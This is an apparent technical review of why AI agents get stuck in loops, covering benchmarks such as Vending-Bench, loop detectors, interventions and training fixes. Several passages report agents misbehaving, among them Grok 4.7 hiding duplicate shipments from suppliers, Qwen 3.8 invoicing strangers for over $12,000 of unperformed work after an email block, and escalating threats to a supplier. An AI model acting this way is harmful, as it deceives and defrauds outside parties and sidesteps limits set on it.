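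Of the 68 loops, 17 retry without limit after an error, 16 keep running tools for as long as the model outputs tool calls, and 14 let agents exchange messages with no limit on turns. The rest involve cyclic workflows, messages that re-enter the program, or agents that hand work back and forth. One virtual assistant from NVIDIA calls the model again whenever it returns an empty reply, each time adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation. The second attempt probably works in most cases. But if the replies stay empty, the context fills with copies of the same instruction, and repetitive context traps models in text loops.

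The 47 projects whose code could loop forever are 0.7% of the total. This figure doesn't measure how many agents actually looped. It also leaves out agents that make no progress inside a program with proper limits, because they can't be found by reading source code.

Without a retry limit, the number of calls a program makes depends on the escape probability, which is the chance that each call succeeds. If that chance is 90%, the program needs 1.1 calls on average, and nobody will notice that the limit is missing. If it is 1%, the average is 100 calls. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the first failure repeats forever. A limit of ten calls would stop the loop in all three cases, but at a success rate of 1%, about 90% of the tasks would still fail.

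### A simulated business that stalls

Loops also occur in programs that do have a limit. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered goods by email and told a sub-agent to stock the machine. Its context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Every model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly.

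Most failures began when the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date a supplier had emailed, before the goods had arrived. The sub-agent reported an error. Waiting for the goods to arrive later that day would have solved the problem, but the models treated it as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and wrote to it every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

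In o3-mini's worst run, the model began writing that it would advance to the next day, but not in the format the program required for a tool call. The program replied each time with the same reminder to continue by using tools, and never mentioned the formatting mistake. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. At about 30 tokens per exchange, the loop alone would have filled about 20,000 tokens of the model's 30,000-token context window. A specific error message might have ended the loop at once.

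A run of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that a very long stall can end. The model wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and at message 972 it was still writing complaints about its existence instead of making tool calls. Around message 1,000, it checked its inbox after a new email arrived. About 80 messages later, it worked out from an email's date that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them. It then restocked the machine and made sales.

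A full context window doesn't seem to explain the stalls. Across nine models, the average day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the average day the 30,000-token window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled up.

The model's part in a loop can be separated from the program's by changing one and keeping the other fixed. In Vending-Bench, several models running in the same program had trouble with the same delivery email, so the trigger lay in the environment, but the models differed in what they did next. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, kept the model fixed and changed the instruction that a program applied to each output. The outputs settled into a stable region of meaning under repeated paraphrasing but kept moving under repeated negation. The instruction alone decided whether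 the outputs settled in these loops, but they had no tools, so the result covers only the simplest agent programs.

### Agents that begin well and then run away

In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025), the agents drifted even though nothing went wrong in the environment. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini managed simple simulated resources for 100 steps, in ten runs per model. At each step the model received the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

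In one task, the agent divided up to ten units per step between stocks A and B. Added units earned less as a stock grew, and the task penalized imbalance between the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first split the units fairly evenly, then gave A one more unit at almost every step. From step 11 it put all ten into A, and it was still doing so at step 100, when A stood at 1,076 and B at 154. By the task's formulas, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points in A and would have earned about 6 in B. The penalty for that step was 460.

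Another task required the agent to keep two quantities near a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini had some early lapses, then from step 31 it added increasing amounts to one quantity, mostly going up by five each time: 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 325. That quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, a system that increases one quantity without limit. The comparison describes the outcome better than the mechanism. An agent maximising its harvest score would have switched to B, and one maximising consumption would have had no reason to raise it in steps of five. Both runs look more like a model continuing a number pattern from its own history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation, list it among several explanations, and concede that it might account for some of the apparent maximisation.

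A third run is more direct evidence for self-imitation. GPT-4o mini harvested a renewable resource in a repeating cycle of 2, 3, 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20. The model could have taken 5 at every step and the stock would still have recovered completely.

The paper shows selected runs and gives no failure rates. Some runs went well for all 100 steps, and both models nearly always succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep on target. Both are small models from 2024 that answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to current agents.

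### Errors that feed on earlier errors

If self-imitation is the cause, editing the history should change what the model does next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

If a model gets each turn right with a fixed probability p, the chance of a perfect run of t turns is p^t. This falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p turns, or 69 turns when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, because accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

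The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, so larger size fixed the problem of long contexts, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

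This kind of feedback can magnify a small error rate. Suppose the chance of an error is 1% plus 0.9 times f, the share of errors so far. The share then settles where f = 0.01 + 0.9f, which is 10%. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, it settles at 2%.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may avoid the effect because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they start afresh each time. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. If the first is right, reinforcement learning protects agents against one kind of loop, whatever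 its effect on the variety of their output.

### The two-state chain applied to agents

We can use these observations and the two-state chain from the section on Markov chains to predict how often agents enter loops. In this model, at each step, an agent that is making progress enters a loop with probability a, and an agent in a loop escapes with probability b. The chance that an agent has entered at least one loop by step n is 1 − (1 − a)^n. With a = 0.1%, about 5% of agents have entered one by step 50 and about 63% by step 1,000.

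How much this matters depends on b. The table gives the average share of steps lost to loops, again with a = 0.1% and every agent starting outside a loop.

| Escape chance per step | Average loop | First 50 steps | First 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 steps | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 steps | 2.1% | 8.3% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 steps | 2.4% | 36% | 91% |

After 50 steps the three kinds of agent look similar, but in the long run the worst loses about 90 times as much as the best. A short test therefore measures the entry rate fairly well but provides little information about the escape rate.

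The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same throughout a run and across tasks, which is unlikely. Suppose one task in ten has an entry rate of 1% per step and the other nine can't cause a loop. The average rate is still 0.1%, and 4% of agents have entered a loop by step 50, close to the 5% calculated above. But by step 1,000 the figure is 10% instead of 63%, because almost all the agents that can enter a loop have already done so. The calculation can also underestimate how many agents are in a loop if b falls as a loop gets older, as it often does in text loops.

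An operator can estimate both rates from logs, given a rule for labelling each step as progress or loop. The next section covers such rules, along with a study of looping in terminal agents. The estimates are

a = loops entered / steps spent outside loops,

b = loops escaped / steps spent inside loops.

The estimate of b, the chance per step of leaving a loop, must include loops that were still going when a run ended. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 steps outside loops and 80 loops. Sixty of the loops ended by themselves after 100 steps on average, and the other 20 had each lasted 900 steps when the run stopped. Then a, the chance per step of entering a loop, is 80/100,000, or 0.08%, and b is 60/24,000, or 0.25%, so agents would lose 24% of their time to loops in the long run. Leaving the 20 unfinished loops out of b would raise it to 1% and reduce the estimated loss to 7%.

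If no loop in the logs ended, the estimate of b, the probability of escape per step, is zero, but the true value may be higher. With no escapes in m independent steps, b is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. In the worst of o3-mini's five runs, about 650 attempts failed in a row, so the escape rate in that loop was probably below 0.5% per attempt. Because this was the worst run, the bound can't be applied to typical loops.

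The rate b may also differ between young and old loops, and the rate a between kinds of task. If the differences are large, a single pair of rates will give poor forecasts, so the rates are worth calculating separately for each group.

### What breaks a loop and what preserves it

The strongest reason to expect agents to escape loops is that they keep receiving new information. The email that preceded Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery is one example, and a failing test that reports a different line of code each time could work the same way. But an observation helps only if it differs from the last one. An identical error message only repeats the same text, and unlimited retries after an error were the most common pattern that Hou and colleagues found.

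A second agent can notice that the first is repeating itself, but it can also join the repetition, as happened in the conversations between models. Of the 68 confirmed program faults, 14 were conversations between agents that had no forced stopping point.

Clearing the context should help most against self-imitation, since it removes the history that the model imitates. This works only if nothing stored outside the context restarts the loop. Agents often keep notes, summaries of earlier work or a to-do list, and read them after a reset to decide what to do next. If the to-do list includes "Next: fix the login page error", the agent may repeat the same failed attempts even with a fresh context.

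Suppose a program clears the context every 200 steps, and the notes restart the loop with probability r. The chance of escape is then roughly (1 − r)/200 per step. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of entering the loop at each step and the notes never restart it, the agent spends about 17% of its time in the loop in the long run. If the notes restart the loop nine times out of ten, that share rises to 67%, even though the program clears the context just as often.

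There is little direct evidence that notes preserve loops. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never read them again, so the summaries can't have preserved a loop. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reports that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers and had made this a written policy. This shows an agent turning a habit into a written rule, which can outlast the messages that led to it, although the policy itself isn't a loop.

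Notes can also end a loop, as in the earlier example of an agent that counts its failed attempts in a file. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter the model wrote down and read back at every step worked where the running total in the earlier experiment had failed. But inserting blocks of extra text into the context damaged the counter much more than the rest of the step, so it seems safer for the surrounding program to keep the count.

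### How current agents compare

By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This limits how common permanent loops can be. If a task takes 2,000 steps and an agent finishes it half the time, its chance of entering a permanent loop can be at most 0.035% per step. If the chance were 0.1%, it would finish only 14% of the time. Success rates are much weaker evidence about temporary loops, because an agent that escapes within ten steps loses hardly any time.

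The newest vending-machine results support the same conclusion. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and the program trims the context at 69,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, give or take $1,074. That uncertainty is too small for any of its runs to have stalled early and ended with nothing, which would have pushed it above $3,000. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 $11,182. Newer models don't always earn more, since Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5.

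These sums aren't directly comparable with those from the original benchmark, which had different rules and shorter runs. But they make it very unlikely that the best current agents often stop selling for good, as all the 2025 models did in some runs.

The agents still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an independent description of the benchmark, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. The final balance doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from poor negotiation, missed opportunities or months of repeating a mediocre routine.

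Agents with real money have done worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made no revenue. Almost all of them chose to spend most of the time in a sleep mode, one for more than 40 hours. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 online businesses with $1,000 each. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. The model that lost the least, GPT-6.2 Astra, had sold nothing.

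Three days is too short to call a new business stuck, and waiting costs less than advertising to people who won't buy. Still, the repeated sleeping resembles what happened in the original Vending-Bench when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee. GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Loops that look like work

An agent that keeps reorganising working code is harder to spot than a sleeping agent, because every change is different, the tests still pass and the log appears to show steady progress. A program that counts repeated commands would miss this loop, because only the purpose of the actions repeats.

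Such a loop can waste more time than plain repetition even if agents enter it much less often. Suppose a monitor catches plain repetition after ten steps on average, so that b is 10%, and agents enter it with probability 0.1% per step. They lose 1% of their time. If they enter a productive-looking loop a tenth as often, but nothing catches it and b is 0.01%, they lose half their time in the long run. Over the first 1,000 steps they lose nearly 5%, which is still several times the loss from plain repetition.

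Busy agents also affect other people. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages in the Bottleneck Labs trial, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. A simple loop detector could classify this change of method as progress, even though the agent was still contacting strangers and earning nothing. Such a detector could also miss Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats to its supplier, because each email was a valid action with new wording.

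Reinforcement learning could encourage this behaviour if the reward measures activity. The reward for Verma's search agent, for example, partly measured its search behaviour. Rewarding correctness doesn't rule the problem out, since attempts also grew much longer in the EvoTrainer run on software bugs.

None of these studies measured endless refactoring, so its frequency is unknown. A direct test would be to give coding agents a finished program and an open-ended instruction to improve it. Reviewers who didn't know the order of the changes would then judge which ones to keep. If the share worth keeping fell towards zero while the agent kept making changes at the same pace, that would be good evidence of a loop.

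## Detecting a loop and escaping it during a run

An operator who can't retrain a model can still watch its output and intervene when it gets stuck in a loop. The simplest detectors need only the text or the log of tool calls. Others read the network's activations, which requires control of the software that runs the model.

### Counting repeats

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that kept calling one tool with identical arguments, for example to read a file that didn't exist. The program already capped the number of steps and limited consecutive reads, but both safeguards took effect late, and the read limit also counted reads of different files. The developers added a detector that turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short code and looks for identical codes among the last 20 calls. It catches a loop within three repetitions.

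What a loop detector catches depends on what it counts as a repeat. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, according to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026). That rule alone would miss an agent that alternates between two actions. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counts both patterns and leaves out the first occurrence, so six identical actions make five retries, and four rounds of an alternating pair make three.

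The detector in *ShortOPD* (2026) compares each of the last 512 tokens with the token p positions earlier, for every p from 1 to 10. This finds a repeated word or short phrase but usually misses a repeated 20-token sentence. No rule that counts exact matches can find a loop that is worded differently each time.

### Compression

Compression programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, so a loop compresses much more than ordinary text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), compression reduced human text to 54% of its size and machine-written text to 59%. A 100-character sentence repeated 100 times shrinks to about 2%. A detector based on compression doesn't need to be given the length of the cycle, and it still works when the wording changes slightly.

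The compression ratio changes slowly if it is calculated over the whole output. If 10,000 characters of ordinary text are followed by 2,000 characters of repetition, the ratio falls only from 54% to about 45%, so it is better to measure a recent stretch. *LoopGuard* (2026) requires three signs together: a low compression ratio, a low share of distinct tokens and a minimum length. Tables and lists of digits can show all three without being loops, and a paraphrased loop may show none.

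### Entropy and the terminal-agent study

An entropy detector needs the model's token probabilities, which aren't available for some hosted models. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate the entropy of each action taken by command-line agents. In runs that ended in a loop, action entropy drifted below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

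The detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a sliding window of recent action entropies with a baseline from runs that didn't loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts the pairs in which the recent one is higher. Suppose the baseline values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the recent ones are 0.65, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The recent value is higher in one of the 16 pairs. Only 2 of the 70 possible orderings give a count this low, so it would occur about 3% of the time if the two groups didn't differ. The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme value can't decide the result.

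But a monitor repeats the test throughout a run. With a 3% threshold, 100 independent tests on a healthy run would raise at least one false alarm 95% of the time, so the threshold for continuous monitoring must be much stricter than for a single test.

A fall in entropy is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent is looping or that it has just worked out what to do. *TIDE* (2026) found very low action entropy on loop steps and attributed most loops to overconfidence. But Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found that falling entropy correlates strongly with high-quality tool calls.

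### Comparing meanings

A program can detect a loop whose wording changes by converting each output into an embedding and measuring its distance from earlier outputs. This requires only the text and an embedding model. The program should look back several outputs, or it may miss two-step cycles like those in the paraphrasing experiments. But a small distance may only mean that the agent is still working on the same subject.

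A language model can make a finer judgement. In *The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a monitor read the agent's three most recent steps after every second step and labelled the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If it found a problem, it added advice to the agent's context. Repetition fell by 52–62% on tasks prone to loops, with about 11% more computation. On more structured tasks, the advice made no difference or did harm. These figures are rough because the main comparison had only three runs per condition, each six steps long.

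A monitor that reads three steps would probably still miss an agent that endlessly reorganises working code. Catching that would require comparing the project's state over a much longer period.

### Hidden states and the cumulative sum

Classifiers on hidden states need access to the network's activations, so they work only where the operator runs the model or the provider builds them in. Duan and colleagues, who created LoopBench, average the activations over each sentence and use a linear classifier to turn the average into a score, x. A high score means the sentence resembles text from inside a loop.

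One high score may be a passing doubt. They therefore use the cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which tracks whether scores stay high. After sentence i, it calculates

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in responses that don't loop. Scores above r raise S and scores below r lower it. Because S can't go below zero, a long normal stretch doesn't delay the response to a later change. The alarm sounds when S has been above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

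Here is a made-up trace with r = −1, h = 3 and p = 3.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x − r | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| S | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Sentences in a row above h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The high score at sentence 2 has little effect because the next score is low. The scores stay high from sentence 4 on, S passes the threshold at sentence 5, and the alarm sounds at sentence 7.

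Duan and colleagues set h for each model at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest S in normal responses, and p at 3 to 5. They tested eight reasoning models on statement loops only, since repeated digits can be part of a correct calculation. The alarm went off before the repetition in 64–76% of looping responses, on average 37 to 51 sentences (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) ahead. It also went off falsely in 24–34% of normal responses. With p = 1, early detection rose to 72–86% and false alarms to 40–62%.

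They call the false-alarm rate low, but few operators would accept a monitor that interrupts a quarter of healthy responses. The choice of r may be part of the problem. A common choice for CUSUM is halfway between the normal average and the average after the change. If r equals the normal average, the rises and falls in normal text cancel on average, and S wanders instead of returning to zero. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of sentences, so a long enough healthy response will cross any threshold.

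### Why established loops are the easy case

The same kind of classifier separates text inside a loop from normal text almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a random looping example scores higher than a random normal one, was above 0.98 for every model that Duan and colleagues list. Yet the early alarms built on it missed 24% to 36% of the loops, depending on the model.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a few percent of the responses ended in a loop. They set each detector's threshold so that it would raise an alarm in about 5% of healthy responses, then checked whether its first alarm came before the first token of the loop. The table gives results for Apertus-8B.

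| Detector | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response reached the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Repeated phrases | 0.997 | 14% | 187 tokens after |
| Low token entropy | 0.997 | 11% | 536 tokens after |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |

The length rule separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly because every loop in the study ran to the length limit, but it is useless as a warning for the same reason. Alarms raised at random moments came before the loop 25% of the time, more often than alarms from the phrase and entropy detectors.

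The classifier did nearly as well on Llama-3.1-8B, giving advance warning in 59% of cases, but it did so in only 26% on Mistral-7B. On kinds of prompts not seen in training, these figures dropped to 20% and 12%. The exact start of a loop is also uncertain. In 8–26% of the loops they confirmed, human reviewers moved the starting point that a language model had marked.

Text before a loop may contain little evidence that one is coming. If the model starts to loop because it happened to sample an unlucky token, no detector can predict the loop. Once the loop is under way, hundreds of tokens all show the same obvious signs.

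De Negri and colleagues found no useful warning in token entropy, whereas the terminal-agent study found that action entropy fell long before the loop. Both results may be right, because an agent can spend many turns narrowing down to one failing action before it repeats that action exactly, while the first copy of a looping sentence is often ordinary text. The terminal-agent study also measured entropy as a departure from a baseline, which is a useful warning only if healthy runs rarely show a similar departure.

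### When most alarms are false

Loops are rare in ordinary use, so even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs loop, and a detector catches 90% of the loops and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. It flags 180 of the 200 looping runs and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only 27% of its 670 alarms are correct.

Duan and colleagues tested the CUSUM detector on equal numbers of looping and normal responses. For the smallest distilled Qwen model, it detected 74% of loops early and raised false alarms on 24% of normal responses, so about three in four alarms were correct. At the much lower rate of looping assumed here, about 6% of alarms would be correct early warnings. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% for half the alarms to be real.

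These rates are per run. If a monitor makes 1,000 independent checks in each run, its false-alarm rate per check must be at most about 0.005% to keep the rate per run at 5%.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Ending every flagged run would stop 180 loops but also destroy 490 healthy runs, while sending the agent a short reminder does almost no harm. A second, slower check can also help. If a language model reviews the 670 flagged runs, dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, 171 real and 49 false alarms remain, so 78% are real. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both misjudge the same runs, for example because of an unusual table, the improvement will be smaller.

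### More randomness

An intervention has to end the loop and keep it from returning. If it ends a loop 90% of the time but the loop returns in 80% of those cases, it solves the problem only 18% of the time.

Raising the temperature makes escape more likely at every token, and it works best early in the loop. If each token in a 20-token loop has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, the chance of escaping during one repetition is 2% at temperature 1 and 46% at temperature 2. If further repetition raises the probability to 0.999999, the chance at temperature 2 falls to 2%. The loop may resume when the temperature returns to normal, because the repeated text is still in the context.

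An agent can also phrase its thoughts differently and still choose the same action. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) found that raising the temperature did little to stop agents from overcommitting to one action until it was so high that they couldn't complete a run. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* got better results from higher temperatures with agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes. Lower temperatures led to more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. But fewer retries didn't always bring more success, since an agent can leave a loop and then take another wrong action.

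Duan, Shieh and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature during the run and, separately, summarising the agent's history. The table gives the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature removed more loops than summarising in both models, but the paper favours summarising because it better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Neither method removed more than 40% of loops, and summarising removed only 8% in the smaller model.

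### Changing the context

Summarising the history removes the repeated text that makes further repetition likely, but it can also remove the evidence that the agent has already tried something. *DeLoop* tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and counted a run as looping if the agent ever repeated a call and got the same result. Looping occurred in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% when the program summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens.

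To find the cause, researchers took 300 summarised histories and made two versions of each, one with the record of the latest call and one without. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. But agents whose summaries included a list of past actions still looped in 52–63% of runs, so they often failed to use a record they had.

This result seems to contradict the terminal-agent result, perhaps because one program summarised to break loops and the other summarised routinely to save space. A summary probably helps when the context is full of failed repeats and hurts when the context is mostly useful. This explanation is untested, since the models, tasks and definitions of a loop also differed.

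Adding a message changes the context without deleting anything. When Duan and colleagues inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer" after three repetitions of a statement loop, 58–82% of responses finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. Acting on the early alarm instead raised this to 66–88%. That is only one to four more responses out of 50 for each model, and a response that finished could still be wrong. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, an instruction to summarise the results ended 12 of 14 tool-call loops. The other two continued until they reached the call limit.

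*LoopGuard* deletes part of the key–value cache, the stored computations the model uses to attend to earlier tokens, and leaves the visible text unchanged. This reduces the repeated text's influence on what the model generates next, but only someone who controls the inference software can do it.

### A different model, a fresh start or a stop

Switching models replaces all the transition probabilities at once. Replacing a stuck student model with its teacher helped, although the teacher sometimes got stuck too when the context was repetitive enough. Using a second model to supervise the first is difficult. In *LoopArena*, one model receives a summary after each round of a coding agent's work and outputs instructions on what the agent should do next or when it should stop. The best supervisor achieved strict success on 24.69% of full tasks.

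Restarting the run removes the context that sustains the loop, along with any progress that context holds. If 20% of attempts loop by chance, three independent attempts will all loop 0.8% of the time. But if the task itself causes the loop, for example because a website requires a login, every attempt will loop. Notes kept from the earlier attempt can also bring the loop back.

A step limit ends any loop by a chosen step, but the run ends without a result. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, stops after 25 steps by default, according to Khan and Khan. Stopping at the first detected loop would be too strict, because about 40% of looping runs across the six models in *DeLoop* still completed their task, compared with 67% of loop-free runs.

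A program can also block a repeated call and return the earlier result. On CodeGym, this reduced the loop rate from 57.3% to 46.7%. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the block.

A person can sometimes remove the cause of a loop, for instance by supplying a missing password, which none of the other methods can do. But people are slow to respond, so the program should pause the agent while it waits. If each step takes ten seconds and help arrives after half an hour, an agent that keeps running will repeat itself another 180 times. If only 27% of alarms are real, the person may also soon stop checking them carefully.

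### Repetition that is part of the job

Agents sometimes need to repeat an action, such as checking every minute whether a long computation has finished or rerunning a test after each edit. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* reports that the company's loop detector ended two benchmark tasks in which the agent was legitimately checking on background work. The agent repeated the same command, but the output was changing. Both tasks succeeded once the detector took the output into account.

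In the CodeGym runs with summarised histories, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information. A detector that compared only the calls would have wrongly counted all of these as loops.

Text detectors make the same mistake. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for an internet address in binary. The address contains a run of at least 80 zeros, which Cursor treated as a loop, so it stopped the answer. The error message suggested switching models or starting a new conversation. The user tried both and got the same error, because the fault was in the detector. Putting the digits in a code block avoided the error.

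Comparing results can flag an agent that isn't in a loop. A computation may report "still running" for an hour, and a test may fail with the same message after five different attempts to fix the code. A detector could handle the second case by restarting its count whenever a relevant file changes. Comparing results can also miss a loop. If an agent keeps reloading a broken page that displays the current time, each reload gives a new result.

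A deadline works better than a count of repeated actions when an agent is waiting for something. The agent states what it is waiting for and for how long, and the program wakes it when the result changes or the time runs out. A stuck agent then loses at most the time it asked for, if the program also limits how often it can ask again.

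## Changes to training meant to prevent collapse

Developers can also try to train a model that is less likely to loop in the first place. Early attempts penalised repetition directly. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* added a second term to the usual training loss, which became

−ln p(actual next token) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(c)).

The sum covers every token c that has already appeared in the context, except the actual next token, and α sets the weight of the sum. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6, so the penalty grows as the model gives a wrong repeat a higher probability. The penalty also applies to words such as "the", which any text has to reuse, so a second version had the model generate its own continuations and penalised only tokens in repeated sequences. Together, the two versions removed most of the repeated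 sequences from greedy output.

*Learning to Break the Loop* trained a model on artificially repeated sentences to make each copy less probable than the one before. The model then becomes more likely to escape a loop with each repetition, instead of less likely. This method targets repeated wording, so it may do little against a loop that changes its wording or an agent that keeps finding new reasons for the same action.

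Both studies counted repeats in generated text. There is weaker evidence that the newer remedies, designed for collapse under reinforcement learning, reduce repetition, because their main experiments measured variety, entropy or test scores, and none counted loops in the finished model's answers.

### Changing the target

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's preferences among equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues remove these preferences by adjusting the reward, a method they call MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). Rewards below a chosen threshold stay the same. Among the responses that reach the threshold, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

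R(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)).

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 2%. If each method is treated as a single response with a reward of 1, and β = 0.1, then A, the anchor, keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.30/0.02) = 1.27. The best policy's weights are 0.30 × e^10 for A and 0.02 × e^12.7 for B, which are equal. The policy therefore uses each method in just under 50% of attempts, compared with 93.7% for A and 6.2% for B without the adjustment.

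The rule equalises probability across individual texts rather than across methods, so if method A can be written in a thousand ways and method B in ten, A still gets 99% of the probability. A checker that reads only the final answer also gives full marks to a page of nonsense followed by the right number, and MARA's target makes that page as probable as a clear solution. A short training run won't get near this target, but MARA still depends on a reward that gives bad text a low score.

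GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The results for open-ended chat were less clear. A smaller model trained with GRPO gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. With MARA it gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, but each average had a standard error of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher with a reward model not used in training, but a measure of variety in meaning didn't improve.

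Sinha and colleagues change the target in a different way, by dividing each reward by how common its outcome is:

adjusted reward = reward / max(share of the group with this outcome, ε).

The constant ε limits the adjustment for very rare outcomes. Suppose six of eight rollouts give answer A, one gives answer B and one is wrong, and A and B each have a reward of 1. With ε = 0.1, the adjusted reward is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each A rollout and 1/0.125 = 8 for the B rollout. The six A rollouts also receive 8 in total, so A no longer gets more total reward for being common. Under idealised conditions, the adjustment makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its original reward.

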